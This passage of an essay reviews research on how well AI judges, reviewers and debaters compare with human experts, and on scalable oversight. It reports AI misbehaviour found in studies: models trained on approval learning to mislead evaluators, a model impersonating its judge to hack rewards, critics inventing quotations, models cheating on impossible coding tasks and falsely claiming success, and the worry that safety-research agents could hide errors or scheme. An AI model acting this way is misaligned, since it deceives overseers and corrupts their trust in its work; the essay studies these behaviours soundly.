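GPT-5.5 came second when it was the only judge and third when its votes on its own replies were excluded. It approved its own replies 16 percentage points more often than the other judges did, but it was also about 5 points more lenient towards other models' replies, which leaves about 11 points of apparent favouritism. The preference was statistically significant across all four companies (p = 0.04) but not for GPT-5.5 alone. Because the study tested only one model per company, it can't distinguish a preference for a company's models from a preference for a familiar style. Using several judges together is a fairly simple remedy, since the ranking by all four stayed the same whichever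 one Afrasyab removed.

Using several model judges made the ranking more stable but didn't make the judges as strict as doctors. Two independent clinicians rated 50 of the replies. One approved 52 per cent and the other 70 per cent, while the model judges approved between 66 and 84 per cent. All four models were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. For the remaining three, a comparison with just one clinician would have given a different result depending on which clinician was chosen.

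### What each standard can establish

Researchers have several alternatives to a single expert's rating.

| Standard | What a good result is evidence for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | The model applies that person's standards | Whether her standards are good, and whether she overlooked something |
| Average of independent experts | The match is not just with one person's slips | Biases that the experts share |
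| Experts after discussion | The model's verdicts resemble ones that survived objections | Whether the experts corrected one another or merely converged |
| A field's later verdict | The model agrees with people who had years to criticise and test | Whether the field is right, and whether the model had already read its verdict |
| An outcome | The model can predict what happens | Luck, and whether the model's reasons were good |
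| A planted flaw | The model can notice flaws of that kind | Flaws nobody knows how to plant, and false alarms |
| Logical consistency | The model avoids some provable mistakes | Whether its consistent answers are true |

A field's later verdict reflects a lot of checking, but it is hard to use fairly. A model that has read modern physics textbooks will reject the aether, but this doesn't show that it would have judged better than the physicists of 1880. The later verdict may also share the biases of earlier ones. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) describe a plan to compare a model with paid expert reviewers, partly by checking which better predicts where papers will be published. They acknowledge that publication is not the same as quality. They also describe earlier research in which models' ratings of economics papers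 broadly matched journal rankings but favoured authors from elite institutions. If journals favour the same institutions, this bias would make a model's predictions more accurate.

Checking judges for logical consistency requires no experts. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two judges who disagree can't both be right. Suppose they mark 100 answers as correct or incorrect and disagree about 30. One of them is wrong each time, so they have made at least 30 mistakes between them, and at least one judge has made 15 or more, but we can't tell which one from the disagreements alone. If they agree about all 100 answers, they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time. The method also assumes that every question has a right answer, which people may dispute when the question is whether an objection succeeds.

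### One judge or a whole process?

Researchers also have to choose between comparing individuals and comparing processes. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the flaw in Kempe's proof, so it would be unfair to compare a chatbot's answer with their settled opinion. Most individual mathematicians of the time would have failed that comparison too. A milder version of the problem arises when the standard is a rating that experts agreed on after hours of discussion, as in part of the research on LMCA. A model that rates an argument once, with nobody to object, doesn't have the benefit of that discussion.

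The comparison can also be unfair to the human reviewer. An AI review system may read a paper in several stages, search the literature, run code and criticise its own draft. If it does better than a reviewer who had one free evening, that may be because it had a better process.

A fair comparison is between one model and one person, given the same information and similar opportunities to check their work, or between a group of models that criticise and check one another and a group of people who do the same. Models can do better in one comparison and people in the other, because a group gains more from its members when they make different mistakes.

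Suppose a person has a validity of 0.55 and a model has one of 0.70. The average of four people with independent errors would have a validity of about 0.80, as in the calculation for peer reviewers. If the errors of four copies of the model, or of four models trained on similar text, correlated at 0.8, their average would reach only 0.73. The four people would then do better than the four models, even though one model does better than one person. But if the people's errors correlated at 0.2, which is quite possible for colleagues with the same training, the four models would do slightly better.

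Mismatched comparisons can still be useful. An editor considering buying an AI review system can reasonably compare it with the tired reviewers she has. If the system does better, she knows which to use, but she hasn't learned whether models judge papers better than scientists do.

### AI peer reviewers

Peer review allows both kinds of comparison. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could read each paper's files and search the web. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, mattered and had sufficient evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

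| | GPT-5.2 | Top-rated human | Lowest-rated human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticisms that were correct | 86% | 92% | 79% |
| Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported | 60% | 48% | 36% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of its criticisms were useful. That is impressive, since the best of about three reviewers is a demanding standard. However, Kim and colleagues told the models to make no more than five criticisms, while people could make as many as they liked and averaged almost nine. The researchers regard this limit as a handicap for the models, but it may have raised their share of useful criticisms, because a reviewer who reports only her five best points will have a higher success rate. In the pooled ratings, which count some criticisms twice, the top-rated humans made 544 criticisms that passed all three tests and GPT-5.2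 made 259.

The scientists' ratings are also an imperfect standard. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed 86 per cent of the time about whether it was correct but only 60 per cent of the time about how much it mattered. GPT-5.2's advantage over the best human came mostly from significance, where the ratings were least reliable. All the papers had been published, so the study provides no evidence about whether AI reviewers would have stopped a hopeless paper.

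The models did less well when compared as panels. When the researchers paired up criticisms from different reviewers, 21 per cent of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3 per cent of the pairs from two people. This is partly because the human reviews contained more criticisms, and longer lists produce more mismatched pairs even when they share several points. But after a rough adjustment for length, each AI criticism still had about 0.9 matches in another AI's review, compared with about 0.3 for each human criticism in another person's. An author who replaced three human reviewers with three AI ones would therefore get much less new criticism from the second and third. Replacing only one of the three seems safer, since AI and human reviewers overlapped only slightly more than human reviewers did with one another, and about a quarter of the AI criticisms were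 ones that no human reviewer had raised.

The largest trial of AI peer review so far was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the full review phase in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The system wrote each review in stages and criticised its own draft before finishing. Humans still reviewed every paper, and the AI did not recommend whether to accept papers.

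In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, especially for finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and put too much weight on minor issues. Participants knew which reviews came from the AI and chose whether to respond, so the survey is better evidence of their preferences than of the reviews' accuracy.

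Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in published papers. The system found 64 per cent of them, while the same kind of model given a single instruction to review the paper found 43 per cent, so a better process made a large difference without a better model. The system found 76 per cent of the errors affecting a paper's correctness but only 45 per cent of those affecting its significance. One stage of the system caught 53 per cent of the errors affecting significance, but the final review left some of them out.

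The 64 per cent can't fairly be compared with the result for the *BMJ* reviewers, who found about three of nine major errors, because the papers and the errors were different, and nobody asked human reviewers to look for the errors in the AAAI test. Counting only the errors that a review catches also gives a high score to a reviewer who complains about everything. A fairer test would give the same papers, with and without the planted errors, to people and models, and count false alarms as well as errors caught.

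Conferences have also begun to use AI alongside people. ICML, another large conference, offered authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before its 2026 deadline, keeping it separate from peer review. NeurIPS designed a randomised experiment for 2026 in which reviewers work alone, with a language model, or with a language model and structured guidance. Senior organisers then assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewers produced them. This experiment is a good test of whether a model improves human reviewing, though the standard is again human approval.

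### Good reasoning and correct predictions

When the outcome of a case is known, researchers can test whether people's ratings of an argument are related to whether its conclusion is right. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to analyse each case and predict the ruling. Three law students then rated how thoroughly it had applied each step of the court's legal test.

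The ratings were almost unrelated to whether the prediction was right, with a correlation of 0.08. Analyses that led to correct predictions scored 4.27 out of 5 on average, and those that led to wrong ones scored 4.20. Instructions written by a legal expert made the model's analysis more thorough but did not make its predictions more accurate.

It is safer to conclude that a thorough-looking analysis didn't guarantee a correct prediction than that good legal reasoning is useless for predicting rulings. The court found a violation in 77 per cent of the cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would have been as accurate as the model was with the expert's instructions. The model also lacked the two sides' submissions, which sometimes decided a point. The correlation comes from only 60 ratings of 22 cases, and nearly all the ratings were high, so a modest relationship could easily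 have gone unnoticed. The court's ruling is also a human verdict, and a student who disagreed with it might have been right.

Raina and colleagues also had three models rate the analyses. The models' ratings agreed with one another much better than the students' did (0.41 against 0.09), but correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the model judges were reliable but not valid. Their figures are too weak to support this because the students' average was a noisy standard. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's ratings, the average of three students' ratings has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with it at only about 0.48.

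Science provides a larger set of outcomes. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a benchmark built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Six models were asked several kinds of question about advances that came after their training data ended.

Given four methods, GPT-5.4 chose the one that had led to an advance 79 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But no model did much better than chance at predicting whether a given advance would happen. When models had to propose a method themselves, their proposals scored much higher for feasibility than for resemblance to what scientists eventually did. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the score for specific detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10, while resemblance rose only from 2.2 to 3.3.

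A reader who judged these proposals by their detail and plausibility would therefore have overestimated how much the models had improved at forecasting. However, a proposal can differ from what scientists did and still work, so the difference doesn't prove that the idea is bad. The questions about whether an advance would happen may also have been unusually hard, because the researchers made some of them by altering real findings.

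People correctly answered 73 per cent of yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI, and GPT-4o answered 52.5 per cent correctly. GPT-4o was already old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. The people also took the test after the advances had been made. They were told to skip any they recognised, but they may have half remembered others.

### Predicting experiments

Models have done better against experts when asked how a particular experiment turned out. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed neuroscientists and language models two versions of a research summary, one with the real results and one with altered results. The models picked the real version about 81 per cent of the time and the experts about 63 per cent.

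*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compared a specially trained system with groups of five experts at judging which of two AI research ideas had worked better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 difficult pairs, the system was right 64 per cent of the time and the experts 49 per cent, a difference of only seven pairs. The experts did no better than a coin toss, so beating them here doesn't require much insight. Other researchers have begun training much smaller models for the same task (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, 2026).

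Experts may be better than models at judging when their own predictions are reliable, an advantage that average accuracy doesn't show. In *SciPredict* (2026), which covers experiments in the natural sciences, experts were right about 80 per cent of the time on questions they thought they could answer without doing the experiment, and about 5 per cent of the time on those they thought they couldn't. The models showed no comparable ability to identify which of their predictions were reliable. An adviser who knows when she is guessing is more useful than an equally accurate one who doesn't, because people can ignore her guesses.

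*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison of processes. It tests how well models and people design experiments and learn from the results. In each of eight AI research tasks, a person or a model proposed experiments to the same AI programmer, which ran them and reported back. Each participant had the same limit on computing time and was scored on new data. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task, and the best of their attempts became the standard.

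The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The margin of error was wide (1.15 to 4.37), but fluent prose could not have influenced the score. A run by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

These tasks gave quick, clear feedback, which conceptual questions lack. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the scores in four of the tasks and retested two older models. Both became roughly half as efficient. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and nobody tested how much less efficient people would be without the scores. But the drop fits the idea that much of a good researcher's apparent judgement comes from being able to check their ideas. The one thing the experts still did better was telling real improvements from chance. The strongest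 of them began by measuring how much results varied by chance and ignored any smaller improvement, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment.

### Expert judgement or expert habits?

All this could be evidence that models already judge about as well as a typical expert, or that they have only picked up experts' habits. These habits are rules of thumb that usually work, such as suspecting a hidden "ought" whenever somebody derives an "ought" from an "is".

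The first reading is well supported for designing and predicting experiments, at least where feedback is quick, because measured results don't depend on anyone's habits. It has some support in peer review, although the standard there was mostly scientists' opinions. For conceptual arguments, we can't yet tell which reading is right, because a model that understood an argument and a model that imitated people who understood it would both score highly on a dataset like LMCA.

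The difference may also be smaller than it sounds. A typical expert relies on habits too, and good habits are a large part of what training provides. The readings differ in unusual cases where the habit gives the wrong answer. In the argument about Aunt Dahlia, Claude Opus 4 fell for the familiar objection and the experts didn't, but one example with one older model is weak evidence.

Researchers could write many such cases in pairs, so that a familiar objection succeeds against one argument and fails against a nearly identical one. They would give both versions and the same time to think to models and to individual experts who had never seen the dataset. An expert who relied on habit would do as badly as a model that relied on it.

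A second test would compare how models and people respond to criticism. Each judge would give a verdict, read an objection and decide whether to change the verdict. Some objections would be sound and others only look sound, so the test would show whether judges can tell them apart or simply give way to both kinds or resist both. If people's verdicts improved more after sound objections and people were misled less by the others, a group of people could reach better verdicts than a group of models, even if the individual models gave better verdicts at first.

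## What happens when AI systems are trained on fallible verdicts?

A judge's mistakes matter much more when developers use the verdicts to train a model than when they use them only to measure its performance. Measuring a model doesn't change its answers, so a rare mistake stays rare, but training makes the model produce more of whatever the judge rates highly, including bad answers that the judge mistakes for good ones.

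Suppose a judge marks many answers to a hard question out of 10, and we pick the one with the highest mark.

- One answer in 100 is wrong but contains an invented quotation that always fools the judge, who gives it 10.
- Half of the other answers are right. The judge gives a right answer 9 with probability 0.6, and otherwise 5.
- The judge gives an ordinary wrong answer 9 with probability 0.2, and otherwise 5.

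A developer has a model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest mark, breaking ties at random. Among the ordinary answers, three-quarters of those marked 9 are right and a third of those marked 5 are. So

P(kept answer is right) = 0.99ⁿ × [¾ × (1 − 0.6ⁿ) + ⅓ × 0.6ⁿ]

Here 0.99ⁿ is the chance that no answer contains the invented quotation, and 0.6ⁿ is the chance that none of n ordinary answers gets a 9.

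| Answers to choose from | Average mark of the kept answer | Kept answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 50% |
| 4 | 8.5 | 67% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 68% |
| 100 | 9.6 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | under 0.01% |

Someone who tested this judge on 100 ordinary answers would see about one invented quotation, and might reasonably conclude that the judge was decent. Picking the answer it marks highest from a handful does give better answers. But when there are 100 to pick from, the winner usually contains an invented quotation, so the winning marks keep rising while the winning answers get worse.

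A flawed judge is sometimes less dangerous than this. If marks and quality both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.55, as they might for a single peer reviewer, the best-marked of 100 answers will on average be about 1.4 standard deviations better than a typical one, compared with 2.5 for a perfect judge. Problems arise when an answer can get a very high mark without being good. Training is good at finding and exploiting ways to do this, which researchers call reward hacking. It makes highly marked kinds of answer more common, so a trick that appeared once in 100 answers can end up in most of them.

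### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human preferences has this effect on people. The study used two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. People checked work each model had produced before and after training, without knowing which version it came from. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide between two answers. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code.

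The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using rewards either from a model that imitated people's ratings of similar arguments or from a model of general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on simple tests.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
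|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so less effort doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained models had become better at inventing evidence and at sticking to one line of argument. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58 per cent for the original model's program.

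When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem. The numbers are a poor guide to current systems, because the models were small and old and the evaluators had little time.

A related problem is sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model to be helpful could make it more sycophantic. Their experiment on misleading people was less natural than Wen and colleagues' because they told the model to deceive.

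More recently, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested which features of a text persuade people. In the study, 369 people read debates in which two AI speakers accused different suspects in a detective story. In most of the debates, one speaker used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's view. These techniques moved verdicts towards that speaker by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not the speaker was accusing the real culprit. The usual effect may be smaller, because the researchers kept only debates in which the techniques had swayed at least one of six language models.

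### Errors that reviewers don't see

Bowkis and colleagues worry about developers using AI agents to research how to make the next generation of AI safe. This research would produce an overall estimate of how likely the new system is to be scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents don't sabotage the research. Reaching it involves tasks for which human judgement is "systematically flawed", such as deciding how well a system's honesty in a test predicts its behaviour elsewhere. An agent that learns these tasks from human feedback will also learn the humans' errors.

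Reviewers may find an agent's errors harder to spot than a colleague's, for several reasons. When an agent is trained on human approval, the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the system under test that it is being tested. Future agents may use concepts that reviewers can't follow, and may produce more research than anyone has time to read properly.

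A safety estimate can also be wrong when every paper behind it is sound given its assumptions. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, all ten would mislead in about one case in ten million. But if all ten depend on one theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that all ten mislead. Human researchers share assumptions too, but agents that are copies of one model also share its training data and everything it learned from its rewards. The trial with AI peer reviewers supports this concern, because their criticisms overlapped much more than those of human reviewers.

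Developers who rely on trial and error may discover such a mistake only after they have released a dangerous system. Even if nothing went visibly wrong, the system would help assess its successor, so a mistake in one assessment could affect the next.

This argument is about what could happen, and direct evidence for it is limited. Bowkis and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that models will fake success, but they include only the cases researchers caught, and nobody can list the errors that everyone has missed. The best substitute for such a list is probably an experiment that Bowkis and colleagues suggest, in which one team gets an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

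### Judging the process as well as the output

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because his goal is more modest. He wants AI systems that do safety research as well as the best people, and people already evaluate research of that standard by their colleagues. He admits that people usually have some reason to think a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, which they may not have with an AI system.

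He therefore distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and who reviewed it. People often combine the two judgements. A detective who hears a detailed and consistent alibi may believe it partly because few suspects could invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove little, because it could easily make one up.

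Researchers can judge an AI system as a process by studying how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. They might train a model on easy physics problems and see whether it also answers moderately hard ones honestly and well. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on problems too hard to check. They can also try to read a model's goals from its internal workings. A scheming model could undermine all the evidence from its behaviour by behaving well in every test, so Carlsmith thinks detecting scheming is especially important.

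Carlsmith would first automate research that experiments can test, then use that automated research to improve how people evaluate work that can't be tested this way. Researchers could plant a subtle mistake in a philosophical argument, find people who miss it, and see whether AI assistance helps them notice it. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can reproduce them with the model's help.

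Bowkis and colleagues object that if nobody can evaluate the task that matters, nobody can confirm that success on easier tasks has carried over to it. The evidence so far on whether it does carry over is mixed. More capable models are generally better judges of philosophical critiques, but extended reasoning, which companies probably train mostly on mathematics and code, made little difference to those judgements. Carlsmith's experiments still seem well worth doing, because they could show that a method of evaluation doesn't work before anyone relies on it. If a method passes, people will still have to judge how far to trust it on questions the experiments didn't cover.

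### Can machine feedback replace human feedback?

A model judge can rate thousands of arguments overnight and apply much the same standards throughout. Researchers can ask it to explain a rating, reword the argument and ask again, or repeat the same objection fifty times. Training on a few hundred expert ratings can also make a model much better at recognising bad critiques, as it did for the model trained on LMCA, but nobody had written those critiques to get high ratings from that model.

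In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and the judge's approval as the reward. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while its reward kept rising. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

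A human reader would probably have noticed that trick straight away. Model judges and people miss different flaws, which is a good reason to have people check the answers a model judge rates highest.

Adding more model judges helps much less than adding more people with independent opinions. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models at deciding whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61 per cent of the time and the best single judge 89.55 per cent, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes. If each judge's errors have a correlation of ρ with every other judge's, then K judges reduce random variation only as much as

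K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. With ρ at 0.8, three judges are worth 1.15 independent ones, and 100 judges are worth 1.25. The jury theorem's promise of near-certainty depends on independence, so it doesn't apply to a hundred copies of one model. A developer can tell one copy to be a sceptic and another to be an optimist, but both will still tend to miss whatever their training left out.

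*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites several experiments in which judges who questioned a single AI or human adviser were less accurate than judges who heard two opposing debaters. With human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. The advisers in these experiments had to defend a wrong answer half of the time. Real advisers are usually wrong less often, so the experiments exaggerate the danger, but they show why a judge might want to hear from an opponent.

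### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers to a question in front of a human judge. The judge picks the winner, and developers train both systems to win. This would encourage honesty if lies are harder to defend than to expose. The method, called debate, still trains systems on human approval, but it gives each debater a reason to point out errors in the other's argument that the judge would otherwise miss.

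Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of two AI systems advising someone on a holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of passports, but she can easily see that the reply answers the objection. She doesn't need to hear every argument. If the first system is a good debater, it will have chosen its best objection, so the failure of that objection suggests the others would have failed too.

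Irving and Askell warned that debate might amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who changes her mind when someone points out a bias could reach better verdicts than she would alone, but one who enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed could do worse, because the debaters would learn to confirm them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only with judges above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew whether people were above it. They therefore called for experiments with human debaters on questions whose answers the researchers knew. In one of their informal trials, on a computer science question, a layperson believed the dishonest debater because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed her misunderstanding.

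The results since then have been mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier ones. In 2022, short debates about long passages didn't make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Without that advantage, it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that the debaters also had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

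These conditions are hard to meet in philosophy. When debaters disagree about a text the judge can't see, they can quote it as evidence, but philosophers who disagree about free will have usually read the same books. And when nobody knows the right answer, it is hard to establish that a debater is better than the judge at recognising it.

Carro and colleagues' own experiments are more encouraging about human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft, and the judges chose between a true and a false statement. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. That is only 7.6 percentage points better than guessing, but the researchers had deliberately arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Questioning a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3 per cent before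 and 48.8 after). When the researchers combined several people's verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Model judges gained less from debate than human judges did. When no false belief had been planted beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this change was not quite statistically significant. Both models knew much more than the human judges at the start, so they had less to learn and more correct beliefs that a persuasive falsehood could overturn.

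In their detective-story debates, Liu and colleagues added a fallacy or jargon to one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the trick. This may be why having an opponent didn't seem to protect the judge from rhetoric. Pointing out the trick might well have helped, because readers who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. The effect of speaker order will be harder to deal with. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Debaters can't correct that by arguing better, though judges could see the speeches in both orders.

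### Training models to debate

The most relevant evidence on training comes from Kenton and colleagues, who compared ordinary training on a model judge's approval with a version in which a critic attacked each solution before the judge decided. One model learned both to write the solutions and to attack them.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
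| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

The more important difference came later in training, when accuracy fell without a critic but stayed high with one. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy high as training continues is valuable.

The critic also learned some bad habits. Kenton and colleagues told one version to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for making the judge reject them, so by the end of training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. The other side's replies were full of capital letters and accusations, but allowing them made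 the judge more accurate.

Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also caution that all their problems had definite answers, and that on questions without them a model judge may be worse at distinguishing sound reasoning from reasoning that only sounds plausible. The experiment is therefore good evidence that criticism can slow reward hacking in mathematics, but only weak evidence that it can do so in ethics or research strategy.

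Another approach is to reward the models for cooperating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. This removes some of the incentive to argue just to win. But if the models share a false assumption, they won't disagree about it, so it won't be brought to the judge.

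### Arguments with a hidden flaw

A dishonest debater can also win by making an argument too complicated for anyone to refute. Suppose the argument reaches a false conclusion in 100 steps, each of which looks 99 per cent likely to be right. The honest debater knows that at least one step is wrong but can't find it. The judge asks which step is wrong, gets no answer and sides with the dishonest debater. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It matters because debate is supposed to let the judge check one disputed step instead of the whole argument.

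Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate as an answer in 2025. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. In the example, the estimator could give every step a 99 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The prover can object to an estimate, but if it can't locate the flaw either, it has no reliable way to show which estimates are wrong. So the honest side no longer has to find a flaw that the dishonest side can't find.

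The mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions, including that small changes in the estimates don't completely change the conclusion. Many real arguments may not satisfy this. Existing methods also deal poorly with smaller claims whose errors are correlated, according to Bowkis and colleagues. If all 100 steps depended on one doubtful assumption, multiplying their probabilities would give the wrong answer. Some of the smaller claims will also still be hard to judge. A debate about Singer's drowning child might quickly reach the question of whether distance matters morally, and nobody may know how to break that question down further. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking a question down is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of safety research.

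### Would cheap criticism make philosophers agree?

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman said he expects advanced AI to extend expert advice to fields that lack a scientific consensus, including philosophy, history and foreign affairs. Optimists hope such advice would lead people to agree on the answers. Today, a philosopher may wait a year for two referees' comments. AI systems could check her argument against everything else she has written, question her about each premise and test the same way of reasoning on questions with known answers, at very little cost. Science corrects itself slowly and imperfectly by similar means, so doing much more of this checking might have a large effect.

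Sceptics reply that people understand far better how science makes progress than how philosophy does. The two fields seem to work differently, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the same AI methods suited both. Optimists answer that people who are good at philosophy are often good at technical work too, perhaps because both require intelligence and careful thought. The sceptics respond that many cryptographers are highly intelligent and have to be extremely careful, but they don't think most are good philosophers. This isn't strong evidence, since few cryptographers have tried to be philosophers and it is unclear who should judge the results.

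A more worrying objection is that AI may help people persuade more than it helps them think. Developers can train a model to change readers' minds because they can measure whether a text did so, but they have no comparable measure of whether a reader's new philosophical view is true. If persuasion improves faster than judgement, people could converge on whatever views the most persuasive systems defend, or divide into groups that trust different systems.

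Plentiful criticism from AI systems would probably produce some real agreement. Many philosophical disputes contain ambiguous terms, factual mistakes and objections that someone answered decades ago, and AI systems could find far more of these than referees do. But if Chalmers is right that philosophers can usually reject a premise and still hold a reasonable position, more criticism won't necessarily settle the big questions.

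If people and AI systems agreed, their agreement would not be much evidence of truth without an independent explanation, because systems that learned from the same books and raters might agree for that reason alone. The evidence would be stronger if developers trained several systems separately on the verdicts of rival philosophical schools, and the systems still moved towards the same answer after criticising one another. The developers would also have to rule out that the systems had learned to give in to one another.
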